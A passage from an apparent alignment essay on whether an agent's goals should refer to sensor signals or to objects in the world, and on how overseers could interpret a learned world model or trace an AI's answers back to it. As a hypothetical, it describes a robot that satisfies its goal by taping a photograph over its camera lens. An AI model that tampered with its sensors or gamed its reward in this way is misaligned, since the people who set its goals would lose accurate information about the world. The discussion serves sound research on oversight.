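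Wentworth gives a similar example in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. An AI learns what a person wants from what they type, but sometimes a cat walks across the keyboard. In the comments, a reader argued that machine learning systems would acquire enough common sense to deal with such cases, since common sense helps with prediction. For example, a system that hears of someone receiving "a million packets of hot sauce" will guess the number of packets better if it recognises exaggeration. The reply was that common sense wouldn't help if the AI's goal referred to the keyboard, because the AI could recognise that a cat was typing and still have no reason to disregard the input.

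A goal defined on histories doesn't have to make this mistake. The owner could reward the robot for the probability that the chair is dry, given everything the robot has seen and done. Its history would include taping the photograph to the lens, so that plan would score 0.5 and the umbrella plan 0.9. This works because the robot's goal now depends on a model in which the chair can be wet while the picture shows it dry. That model again includes the chair, or at least a variable correlated with its dryness.

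For some tasks, a goal about a signal works as well as a goal about the object the signal measures. A chess program, for example, needs only the reported result of the game, as long as it can't alter the scoreboard. Goals about signals are safest for an agent that can't tamper with its own sensors.

### Whose need it is

An agent with a goal about the world needs something in its model that varies with what the goal concerns, such as a temperature, a total amount of carbon or a place in a corridor. The model needs to contain an object only if the goal is about a particular thing, like the grandparent's chair, and an ordinary object only if that is a thing people recognise. An agent that serves people will have many goals about ordinary objects, while one that regulates a power grid may have none.

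The agent can use the variable even if nobody else understands it. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved standard ways of representing one another and desires that attach to those representations, and this worked long before anyone studied brains. But De Blanc points out that a programmer who writes the goal by hand must understand the agent's model, which is likely if the programmer designed it but much less likely if the agent learned it from experience.

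Demski and Garrabrant ask for world models made of understandable parts, and people like this programmer are the ones who need them. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis notes that human world models seem to be "autosymbolic", meaning the mind that contains one can read it as a structure of symbols. But a person can't read someone else's model that way, let alone a robot's.

Overseers could instead rely on the AI's answers to their questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an AI that is rewarded for answering questions correctly, for example about a temperature in a report. Developers can check such an answer against the report, but they have no record that shows whether a glider passed between two sensors, or whether the chair behind the photograph is dry. In those cases they need a way to trace the answer to the part of the model it came from. *Constituting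 What Counts* argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that the aim should be a meeting point between the two pictures, not a single correct ontology that the AI has to learn. On that view, overseers need a dependable translation into their own objects, but the agent's model can keep its own form.

The translation will be easier to build and check if the model already has separate parts, but this may make the model larger. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, a weather diary that gives each day its own digits takes about 1.67 bits per day, compared with 1.58 for the most compact one. The readable diary is only about 5% longer, but nobody knows how much larger a readable model of a kitchen would be. An agent with barely enough memory for its task has no reason of its own to use more memory for readability, so the people who want the readable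 version would have to insist on it.

People who set an agent's goals or oversee it wouldn't have to insist on tables and chairs in its world model, because people can learn to recognise new things. A cleaning robot's owner, for example, could learn in a few seconds to recognise the dusty strip along the skirting board.
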